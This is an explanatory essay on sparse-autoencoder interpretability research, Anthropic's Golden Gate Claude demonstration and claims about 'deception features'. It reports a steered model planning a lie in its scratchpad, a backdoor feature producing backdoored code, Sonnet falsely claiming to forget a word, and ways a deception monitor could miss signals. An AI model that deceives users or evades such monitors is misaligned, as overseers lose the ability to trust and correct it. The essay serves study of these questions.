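# Golden Gate Claude and the "deception feature": what was shown, what was reported and what the researchers said

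## What a feature is and what its label can and cannot tell you

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is a study of the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model the company released in March 2024. The researchers split that activity into millions of components, which they call features, and matched many of them to recognisable concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code, flattery and deception. Anthropic published the study in May 2024 and also let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. Journalists, companies and officials have since drawn on this line of research for claims about what AI models know, want or conceal.

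The study is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Whether a claim about a "deception feature" is justified depends on how this tool produces features, where the label "deception" comes from, and what researchers do when they turn a feature up.

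### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token is represented by a long list of numbers, which are the model's activity at that point. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that does simple arithmetic. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, so the obvious way to explain the model would be to find out what each neuron represents.

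Trying to interpret a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination corresponds to a direction in the space of possible neuron activity. A space with many dimensions has room for a great number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the concepts barely interfere with one another.

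The arrangement works only if each concept is rare, because two concepts that often appeared together would be hard to tell apart. Rarity also helps researchers recover the concepts from the network's state. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), parallel work by another group, proposes looking for a set of directions such that any given state of the network can be reproduced by adding together a few of them. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, which is why the full set of features is called a dictionary.

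Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition, but its neurons remained polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces error, it favors the neuron that responds to two contexts.

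In October 2023, Anthropic researchers published results from using sparse autoencoders on a model with one layer and 512 neurons. The dictionary they studied in detail split the model's activity into 4,096 features. One researcher scored neurons and features for how well he could explain them, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a plain-language summary of the result, describes the next main obstacle as engineering rather than science. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues were less sure, and listed among their limitations some "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research".

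### How the autoencoder rewrites activity

The autoencoder has two halves. The decoder rebuilds the model's activity from features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here **x** is the model's activity at one token, a list of *D* numbers, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. *F* is the number of features, usually far larger than *D*. For each feature *i*, **d***ᵢ* is its direction, again a list of *D* numbers. The activation *aᵢ* measures how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant that the decoder adds every time. The encoder computes the activations:

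$$a_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + t_i\right)$$

It multiplies each number in **x** by a learned weight from the list **e***ᵢ*, adds up the products and adds a constant *tᵢ*, which in practice often works as a threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training then adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of}\;\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(a_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + a_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\right)\right]$$

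The average is over the training data, and the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Multiplying by the length of the direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions to match.

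An example with invented numbers shows how reducing one of the two terms can increase the other. Suppose the model's activity consists of only two numbers, the dictionary has three features, the decoder's constant is zero and λ is 0.1. At some token the activity is (3.0, 4.2).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder constant | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
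| tax law | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| bridges | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | −2.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The reconstruction is 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 4.0). Its second number is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. The penalty for one feature at 5.0 is 0.5, which brings the loss to 0.54. Cooking at 3.0 plus tax law at 4.2 would give an exact reconstruction, but the penalty alone would make the loss 0.72. Training therefore moves towards the slightly inaccurate reconstruction with one active feature.

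Neither number identifies a topic by itself, since the first is high for both cooking and bridges, and the second is high for both tax law and bridges. The method would also label a passage about restaurant taxes "bridges" if the passage happened to produce (3.0, 4.2), so it relies on such coincidences being rare.

Templeton and colleagues applied this only to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They used the residual stream, which is the running sum of what all earlier layers have produced. They trained three dictionaries, of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The share of "dead" features, meaning those inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens, was 2% in the smallest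 dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The "34 million features" of the largest dictionary therefore include only about 12 million live ones.

The reconstruction left out up to a third of the variance at that one layer, and the study did not cover the other layers. Failing to find a feature for a concept therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

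### Where the label comes from

Features come out of training with numbers but no names. The bridge feature, for example, is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) usefully treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen property in a model's activity. Features are learned without such labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one detects.

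To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues used two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and printed examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. A person or another language model then reads the passages and writes a short description. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the paper's long list of safety-related features. To check a description, the researchers give Claude only the description, have it predict how active the feature will be on new text, and compare the predictions with the actual activations.

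A label is therefore a hypothesis about a set of passages. According to the paper, the passages behind the "deception" label are about people who fool, trick or mislead others. The collections included none of the user-assistant dialogues that Anthropic had used to train Claude to converse, so the label is not based on any observation of Claude deceiving anyone.

The top passages can also flatter a label. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons look as if they had a single meaning until one examines weaker activations. They therefore tested features at every strength, and their best worked case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When the feature was barely active the share was 25%, and at high activation it was 98%. This is the feature's specificity: how often the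 concept is present when the feature is active. (Statisticians would call it precision, and doctors use "specificity" for something else.)

Sensitivity, conversely, is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. The Arabic feature did less well on this measure. In the sample, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic-script feature was active. A reader relying only on the labelled feature would have concluded at each "al-" that the text was not Arabic.

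For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team measured specificity by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activating passages per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). For the four simple features tested this way, strong activations matched the labels well. The team had no comparable measure of sensitivity. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time. This result is reassuring for a landmark, but it is hard to see an equivalent check for deception, because instances of deception don't all resemble any one sentence.

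In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later measured how reliably a feature activates on passages similar to those known to activate it. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the passages that failed to activate a feature were nearly always on topic.

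Six per cent is a modest share, but the researchers had to exclude almost four fifths of their sample before testing, because those features were too rare or did not respond even to shortened versions of their own examples. They acknowledge that the remaining features may be the simpler ones. They also found that wider dictionaries do worse on average. In early trials, adding a feature's automatic description to the examples made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general. A feature's label can therefore be broader than what the feature detects.

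### How steering works

Passages show when a feature is active. They cannot show that the activity does anything, and Templeton and colleagues say so: a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function at all. Hence the second kind of experiment, steering, which their methods appendix describes. At every token the researchers

1. run the model up to the middle layer and record its activity **x**;
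2. pass **x** through the autoencoder and split it into the reconstruction and the error that the reconstruction leaves over;
3. fix, or "clamp", the chosen feature at a set value within the reconstruction and leave all other features as they are;
4. add the error back unchanged and let the remaining layers run on the result.

Because the error goes back in, the procedure reduces to adding one arrow to the model's activity:

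$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - a_i\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

where *c* is the clamped value. Researchers state *c* as a multiple of the highest activation they saw for that feature in the autoencoder's training data, so "5×" means five times the observed maximum. The value may be negative, although the encoder itself never produces a negative number.

One of the paper's steering experiments used a feature that is active on programming errors. With the feature at 3×, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At −5×, when given a program with a misspelt variable, it predicted the output of the corrected program. The feature's label was based only on passages where the feature was active, so the matching effect on output is real evidence that the label describes part of the feature's role.

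Templeton and colleagues report that interesting effects typically require clamping a feature to values outside its natural range, and that at around ±100× the model produces nonsense, such as one token repeated over and over. They suspect that large values are needed because clamping changes one feature without changing the others that usually accompany it. In the toy case, suppose that the highest activation ever observed for "bridges" is 5.0, and we clamp it to 10× that value during a recipe whose activity is (2, 0). The activity becomes (32, 40), a state that no ordinary text would produce. A steered model's output is therefore primarily evidence about how the model behaves in that artificial state.

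A feature can be good at detecting a concept without being useful for steering. *Steering LLMs?* describes the encoder half of the autoencoder as detecting and the decoder half as generating, and the two don't have to match. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features of two Gemma 2 models on whether a feature is active on the words associated with it and whether turning it up makes those words more likely in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. Turning up a feature that was active on the word "primary" had almost no useful effect, and when the researchers turned it up very far, the model wrote "school" over and over. Another feature scored zero as a detector of hair-related words, but turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair. The scores depend on single words and so may undervalue abstract features, but the results still show that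 a label based on passages doesn't guarantee what steering will do.

### Four claims about a "deception feature"

Near the start of their paper, Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A novelist who writes a convincing fraudster knows about lies and could no doubt tell them, but that doesn't make her a fraud. Applied to features, the distinction gives four claims that need different evidence.

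The representation claim is that some direction in the model's activity stands for deception. This is the "knowing about lies" in the quotation. Supporting it requires evidence that the feature responds specifically to deception, at both weak and strong activations, on text that wasn't used to choose the label. It also requires some evidence that the feature reflects the model and not just the text, because Bricken and colleagues still obtained features when they ran their method on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of those features were tied to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is the best supported of the four claims and the least alarming, since a model trained on internet text would be expected to represent deception.

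The steering claim is that turning the feature up changes the output in the expected way. Testing it requires comparing steered and unsteered answers over many prompts and several strengths, and checking what else changed. A positive result shows that the network can produce deceptive text when the feature is turned up, which is roughly "being capable of lying". A better test of whether the feature matters without steering is to set it to zero in an ordinary run and see how the answer changes. Templeton and colleagues did this for a prompt about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a highly active feature may have little effect on the answer.

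The detection claim is that the feature reliably signals deception, so that one could catch the model lying by monitoring it. Testing this requires a set of the model's own answers that someone has sorted into deceptive and honest by other means. One can then measure how many lies the feature misses and how many honest answers it is active on. Even when both error rates are low, most alarms can be false if the model rarely lies. For example, suppose a model lies once in a thousand answers, and the feature is active on 90% of lies and 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. Neither a list of top passages nor a successful steering experiment shows what the error rates are or how often the model lies.

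The intention claim holds that the model means to deceive, and that its goals or plans can be read from its internal activity. Saying that a model is "actually lying" assumes this claim, because a false statement without intent is only a mistake. To support it, researchers would need evidence about the model's own conduct across many situations. The evidence would have to show that the model misleads when this serves some end and stops when it does not, that the internal activity concerns its own next move and not just the topic of conversation, and that removing the activity ends the behaviour. Researchers would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, one of the features that became active concerned artificial intelligence escaping human control and threatening humanity. They warn that this does not imply malicious goals,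 and suggest that the model may use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its training made it harmless.

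## Golden Gate Claude, the 24-hour public demonstration

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Tuesday 21 May 2024. Later that week it let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a steered copy of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model was ordinary Sonnet except that Anthropic kept the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Visitors to claude.ai, the company's chat site, could click a Golden Gate logo on the right-hand side of the page and ask the model anything. Anthropic warned users in an on-screen notice not to expect "reasonable" responses.

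Anthropic's announcement described some typical answers. When the model was asked how to spend $10, the answer was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. The recipe he got for chocolate-covered pretzels included Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step required a hot-air balloon or a helicopter.

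Willison posted his note at 8:17 am on Friday 24 May. He later added that the model seemed to have gone, about 24 hours after its release. Anthropic's announcement now has a line at the top confirming that the demonstration lasted 24 hours.

Another user, riceissa (2024), posted a longer conversation, *golden gate claude, round 1*, on the same day. It opens with the model welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When riceissa asked who it was, the model replied that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, that it had no physical form, and that it was not obsessed with the bridge. When riceissa asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it answered that it didn't, and that its first message had not mentioned it. riceissa then proposed a game in which the model would give ten replies without mentioning San Francisco or the bridge. The model broke the rule as it accepted, by promising not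 to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". It lost every round and finally gave up, saying it could not resist.

### A "surgical" change

Anthropic wrote that it wanted to let people see the impact its interpretability work could have. Finding and altering features had made the company more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models really work. It said it had made a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and had not asked the model to play a part, added hidden instructions to users' messages or retrained the model on new data.

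This is a fair description of the intervention. Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the activity at one layer, and the rest of the network runs as before. The effects were much less precise. A precise effect would have given Willison a usable pretzel recipe with some remarks about the bridge. His recipe was wrong from the ingredients onwards, and one step contained a nonsense word, in the phrase "divtain the iconic views".

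The invented three-feature dictionary from the explanation of sparse autoencoders (cooking, tax law and bridges) shows one way this can happen. During a recipe, the activity was (2, 0). The encoder's sum for cooking is 2 − 0 = 2, so the cooking feature is active at 2. Clamping "bridges" to 50 moves the activity to (32, 40), and the sum for cooking becomes 32 − 40 = −8, which ReLU turns into zero. The steering procedure leaves the cooking feature unchanged when it rebuilds the activity, but any later part of the network that reads the activity the way the encoder does would no longer detect cooking. In a real model the feature directions are almost at right angles, so each overlap is far smaller, but steering pushes the feature well outside its normal range at every token. This may be what spoiled the pretzels, but that is a guess.

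At the end of the announcement, Anthropic says that it can use the same techniques to change the strength of features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity or deception, and that with further research this could help make models safer. The claim about the techniques is true, since clamping works the same way whatever a feature's label. But the demonstration is not evidence that a feature labelled "deception" is labelled correctly. The bridge is about as easy a test case as one could pick, because it has a unique name and anyone can see whether an answer mentions it. Deceptive answers can't be identified by searching for a particular word.

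### The evidence for the bridge label

There is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge itself. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 to 3. The middle grades were for looser connections, such as a related topic a short distance away in the text. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

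The researchers checked the feature on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They first removed any English in brackets, so the feature could not simply have been responding to the English name. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

The feature's neighbours in the dictionary also fit its label. Features with nearby directions represent other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. A feature that had picked up some accidental property of its top passages would be unlikely to have these neighbours.

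When asked about its physical form, Sonnet usually answers that it is an AI and has none. After the researchers clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed activation, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and said that its physical form was the bridge. A programmers' chat archive, *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, records the wording. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. As with the feature for programming errors, the effects matched labels that the researchers had based only on passages. Here, the features were inactive in the conversation until the researchers clamped them.

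The public model didn't always give the answer in the paper. It told riceissa that its name was Claude and that it had no physical form. Anthropic didn't state in its announcement how far it turned the feature up for the public, so a lower setting could explain the difference, as could different wording or the ordinary variation between a model's answers. As a summary of the demonstration, "Claude thought it was a bridge" fits some of the answers and contradicts others.

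### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

Robert AIZI (2024), a researcher who had also worked on sparse autoencoders, interpreted the same grades less favourably. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 June, he points out that the median activation of the bridge feature is on text that Opus graded as irrelevant to the bridge. The label fits only very strong activations, which he estimates by eye from the published graph to be fewer than 10% of the total. He compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes something water does but gives a misleading idea of what water is.

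He also thinks the way Anthropic presents features makes the problem hard to see. The company's online feature browser shows samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, so an interval near the top gets as much space as one near the bottom, even if it contains only a fraction of a per cent of the activations. He suggests printing the share of activations in each interval next to its samples.

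The poor fit between a feature's label and its weaker activations matters little for steering, because a feature clamped to 10× is far above the range where the label stops fitting. It is a serious problem for monitoring. AIZI gives the example of a system that shuts an AI down whenever the "code error" feature is active. If most of that feature's activations are on text without errors, the system will constantly raise false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the system would then miss some real errors. Golden Gate Claude therefore tested the bridge label at a strength where it was most likely to fit, whereas a deception alarm would have to work on whatever activations the model produces by itself, including weak ones.

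Templeton and colleagues discuss this pattern in the paper. A weak activation might mean that the model is less sure the concept is present, or that the text is about something related, such as another landmark. The dictionary might also separate features imperfectly, features with overlapping directions might interfere with one another, or the label might be slightly wrong. The researchers are not too worried, because they expect very weak activations to mean little. They also observe that rounding these to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Most importantly, they argue, the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and those match the label.

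A commenter on the post took a similar line, with a qualification: removing a feature's small activations damages the model's predictions less than removing its large ones, but it still damages them. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength:

$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\text{sum of activations on bridge text}}{\text{sum of all activations}}$$

In an invented example, the feature is active on 100 tokens. Ten are in text about the bridge, with an activation of 9 each, and 90 are in unrelated text, with an activation of 0.5 each. Specificity is 10% if every token counts equally, and 90 / (90 + 45), or about 67%, if tokens are weighted by activation.

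Weighting is better for measuring what the feature contributes to the model, because its contribution to the activity is proportional to its activation. Weighting doesn't help with an alarm that goes off at every activation, however weak. In the comments, AIZI suggested ignoring activations below about half of the maximum and treating only the rest as meaningful. That would make the labels more trustworthy but leave part of the model's activity unlabeled. He wanted to know how many tokens have even one feature active above that threshold.

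The argument that strong activations matter most is plausible for two activations of the same feature, but it fails for comparisons between different features, as with the prompt about Kobe Bryant. Another of the paper's prompts was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. The two features that did most to make Sonnet continue with "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When the researchers ranked features by average activation, leaving out those tied to the start of the text, the top three included features for the phrase "want to be" and the word "alone", but not the sadness feature.

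The commenter also raised the possibility that the model represents deception partly through weak activations of several features with other labels, which only together make it deceptive. Someone watching the feature labelled "deception" would then see nothing. The commenter thought the code-error experiment counted against this, since changing one feature was enough to make the model ignore a bug. That result offers some reassurance about bugs, but showing the same for deception would take a separate experiment.

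A dictionary may also lack the wanted feature. AIZI took 22 features from the paper's list of safety-related features in the smallest dictionary, looked for counterparts in the list for the largest, and found seven. "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" had a counterpart, a feature for people fooling, tricking or deceiving others, but "betrayal, double-crossing" did not. He took this as evidence that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that the published lists were probably incomplete and gave an 80% chance of finding more matches in the full dictionary. That objection seems right, and it makes the count of seven a weak basis for AIZI's conclusion. Outsiders could not check, however, because Anthropic had the full dictionary and they did not.

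### A joke, a dial, a patient

Many people found Golden Gate Claude funny. Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as "half a joke" that illustrated the method. This reading probably misled the fewest people, since anyone who laughed and concluded that Anthropic could push its model towards a topic had understood the demonstration correctly.

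The blogger Zvi (2024) also saw a possible product in it. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, he imagined users adjusting a model's personality with sliders for more brevity, more humour or less flattery. Game designers could build characters this way, and software could choose the best settings for each question. He expected steering to be very useful, though he worried that people would overestimate the progress the paper represented. The demonstration offered little support for the sliders. A useful humour slider has to add a moderate amount of humour and leave the model able to write a recipe. Golden Gate Claude gave users one fixed setting, which spoiled the recipe. Templeton and colleagues also remarked that steering usually takes values outside a feature's natural range, which is a further reason for doubt because sliders are mostly for small adjustments.

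*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, from the NeuroAI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a concern about who controls steering and asks readers to imagine a model steered to favour a particular politician. The worry is reasonable, since whoever runs a model can steer it without telling its users. But political influence would have to be hard to notice, and users noticed the bridge in the first answer. The demonstration is evidence that a company can push a model towards a topic, but not that it can do so subtly.

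Anthropic had already written of Claude's "mind", in quotation marks, and of a surgical change. The blog Astral Codex Ten used similar language, and Scene Wiki's *Claude*, an index of that blog, quotes a phrase about enhancing "the part of Claude's 'mind'" that represents the bridge. The San Francisco group took the comparison with brains much further. It collected some of Golden Gate Claude's answers, told Claude 3 Opus that they came from an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus noted confabulation, lack of insight and perseveration, which means returning to the same subject after the conversation has moved on. It suggested a form of frontotemporal dementia as a possible diagnosis.

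"Perseveration" describes the model's behavior well. The diagnosis is worth much less, because the group had chosen the examples and told Opus in advance that the patient had dementia. The mechanisms also differ. Dementia destroys tissue, whereas Anthropic removed nothing from Sonnet, and the effect lasts only as long as the clamp does. The bridge feature is a combination of many neurons that also take part in many other features, so the model has no separate "part" for the bridge that could be damaged like a region of the brain.

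Some people felt sorry for Golden Gate Claude. Zvi mentions users who found it a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots. The podcaster Lex Fridman, interviewing Amodei, heard "a sadness" in the model's focus on the bridge and said that people had quickly fallen in love with it. Amodei replied that the intervention on the bridge feature somehow made the model seem more human than any other version, and compared it to a person with an obsession. Both men were describing their impressions of the model's answers, and neither cited any measurement of distress.

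In riceissa's game, the model keeps promising to stop, keeps failing and ends up conceding each round, which in a person would suggest a compulsion. The known cause is that Anthropic was adding the bridge direction to the model's activity at every token, including the tokens of its promises to stop. One can therefore explain the pattern without assuming that this model suffered, though this doesn't settle whether a language model could suffer.

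### Why an obsession with a bridge is not a goal

The demonstration is strong evidence of a causal effect. Turning up one feature made Sonnet put bridge bricks in pretzels, which it doesn't ordinarily do. A large enough push in any direction might well produce strange text, but there is no reason why it should produce text about this particular bridge. The public also chose the questions, so there is much less reason to suspect that the researchers picked their best examples. Zvi raised that concern about the paper, though one of its authors assured him that they had not done so. Anthropic wrote that replies to "most queries" would mention the bridge, but its announcement gives no percentage and no comparison of different strengths. The demonstration also can't show how much the feature matters at its ordinary level, because the feature was turned up.

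The demonstration gives no evidence about goals, although Golden Gate Claude behaved in some ways as if it had one. Someone who wants to talk about bridges looks for chances to do so. If a game forbids the subject, they can avoid it for ten turns, and may do so because they hope to return to it afterwards. Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge while promising not to. Nothing in the transcript suggests that it was choosing when to bring up the bridge, and a constant push towards the topic is enough to explain what it wrote.

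Anthropic made the model focus on the bridge by turning the feature up. Ordinary Sonnet has the same feature but does not keep bringing up the bridge. A model can therefore contain a feature for something, and write about it constantly when engineers turn the feature up, without any tendency to pursue it on its own. The same is true of a feature labeled "deception", so deceptive answers from a steered model would not support the claim that the model intends to deceive.

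Golden Gate Claude made false statements about itself. It told riceissa that it did not keep mentioning the bridge and that its first message had not mentioned it, although that message had begun by welcoming the user to the bridge. Anthropic had amplified a feature for the bridge, not one for deception. Calling these statements lies would mean explaining what the model stood to gain from them, and it is hard to see what that would be. A few turns later, when riceissa pointed out another slip, the model immediately agreed and thanked the user for the challenge.

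## What the 2024 paper found under deception, power-seeking and bias

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists ten features under the heading "Deception and social manipulation", rather than a single "deception feature". They are part of a long list, at the back of the paper, of features that might matter for safety. One is for people who fool, trick or deceive others. Separate features are for lying about what one has done, seeming harmless while being dangerous, and getting close to someone with an ulterior motive. Two others, for text that expresses an opinion and for expressions of empathy, have no obvious connection with deceit. The empathy feature also appears in the main text as an example of sycophancy.

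The other headings are just as loose. The seven features under power-seeking include political revolution, surprise attacks and, oddly, one whose description mentions credit-card theft. Those under bias and misinformation include one for racist views, but also one for debunking myths and one for discussions of women's achievements. A feature can be listed because its topic is bias, whether the text expresses bias or opposes it.

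The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven with narrower meanings. Researchers call this feature splitting. If deceit splits in the same way, there is no fixed number of deception features to find.

### Passages behind the labels

In the main text, Templeton and colleagues pick out five features related to deception, power-seeking and manipulation. For each one they print a few of the 20 passages that activate it most.

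| Feature | What the printed passages are about |
|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | Black-ops teams, blood that must flow only in the shadows, giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym, secret court orders |
| Influence and manipulation | Staying on a boss's radar, getting into people's heads, the way to a man's heart |
| Treacherous turns | A company buyer's bait-and-switch, websites that bring in advertising once they dominate, a prosecutor who need not keep a promise |
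| Biding time and hiding strength | Waiting years for revenge, an army that is not yet strong enough |
| Self-improving AI | Arguments about whether machines could improve themselves without human help |

Much of this text is dialogue that reads like film or television subtitles, and much of the rest looks like online forum discussion. Apart from the passages on self-improving AI, it is about people and companies. The feature named "treacherous turns" has the most misleading name. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak turns against people because it has become strong enough. None of the printed passages for this feature mentions an AI. The list at the back describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the passages better.

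These passages give some support to the representation claim, that Sonnet has directions in its activity for secrecy, revenge and so on. The support is weaker than for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the researchers published no grades from Claude 3 Opus for the five features in the table. Readers therefore can't tell how often the secrecy feature is active on text unrelated to secrets.

### How the researchers searched

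Nobody can read through millions of features, so the team searched for particular ones. They mainly did this by writing a prompt about a concept and checking which features were most active on certain words. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features were the bridge feature, a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of specific bridges and one for famous landmarks.

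The features that respond most strongly to a prompt often concern punctuation or grammar, so the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They often added contrasting prompts and discarded any feature that was active on those too. Sometimes Claude wrote the prompts, such as varied examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers also looked at the neighbours of features they had already found, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next word.

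This is a sensible way to find a feature for a chosen concept, but it can't show that the concept has any special importance in the model. The paper has a rule of thumb for when a dictionary will contain a feature for something. The researchers checked the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency of roughly

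$$f \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is about once in 12 million tokens, or roughly once in a hundred novels. The team tested the rule only on single words, so applying it to deceit is speculative. But lying and plotting revenge appear in text far more often than that, so it would have been surprising if the search had found no features for them.

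### A planned lie in the scratchpad

The experiment closest to the popular idea of a deception feature used the secrecy feature. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 5 times its highest observed activation and let the model write out its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. There it wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

The result supports the steering claim, and a comparison in the appendix strengthens it. For seven features that steered well, the researchers built an alternative direction from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the feature. They subtracted the model's activity on contrasting examples from its activity on examples of the concept, then added multiples of the difference while the model ran. In five of the seven cases, including secrecy, they could steer usefully with the feature but not with the alternative. So a direction merely related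 to secrecy was not enough to steer the model usefully. However, the researchers adjusted the strengths by hand, and they expect that alternative methods might do as well or better with more examples.

The model wrote the plan to deceive in its scratchpad while the clamp was on, so the clamp explains the plan as well as the lie. The plan therefore isn't evidence for the intention claim, even though that claim is about plans to deceive. Such evidence would have to come from the unsteered model. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Zvi accepts that steering makes Claude lie "without any other reason to be doing so".

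A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, had a similar effect. It is active on discussions of backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the researchers turned it up, the model wrote a program containing a backdoor, with helpful comments and variable names such as "socket_backdoor". A programmer who wanted to hide a backdoor would not label it, so steering had added the topic of concealment to the program without making the model conceal anything.

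### Asking the model to forget a word

The researchers caused the lie in the secrecy experiment by steering Sonnet. They also studied a false statement that Sonnet makes without steering, in a case study titled "Detecting and Correcting Deception using Features". When they asked Sonnet to forget a word, it reliably claimed to have done so. It can't forget the word, because the word remains in the conversation, which the model processes every time it answers.

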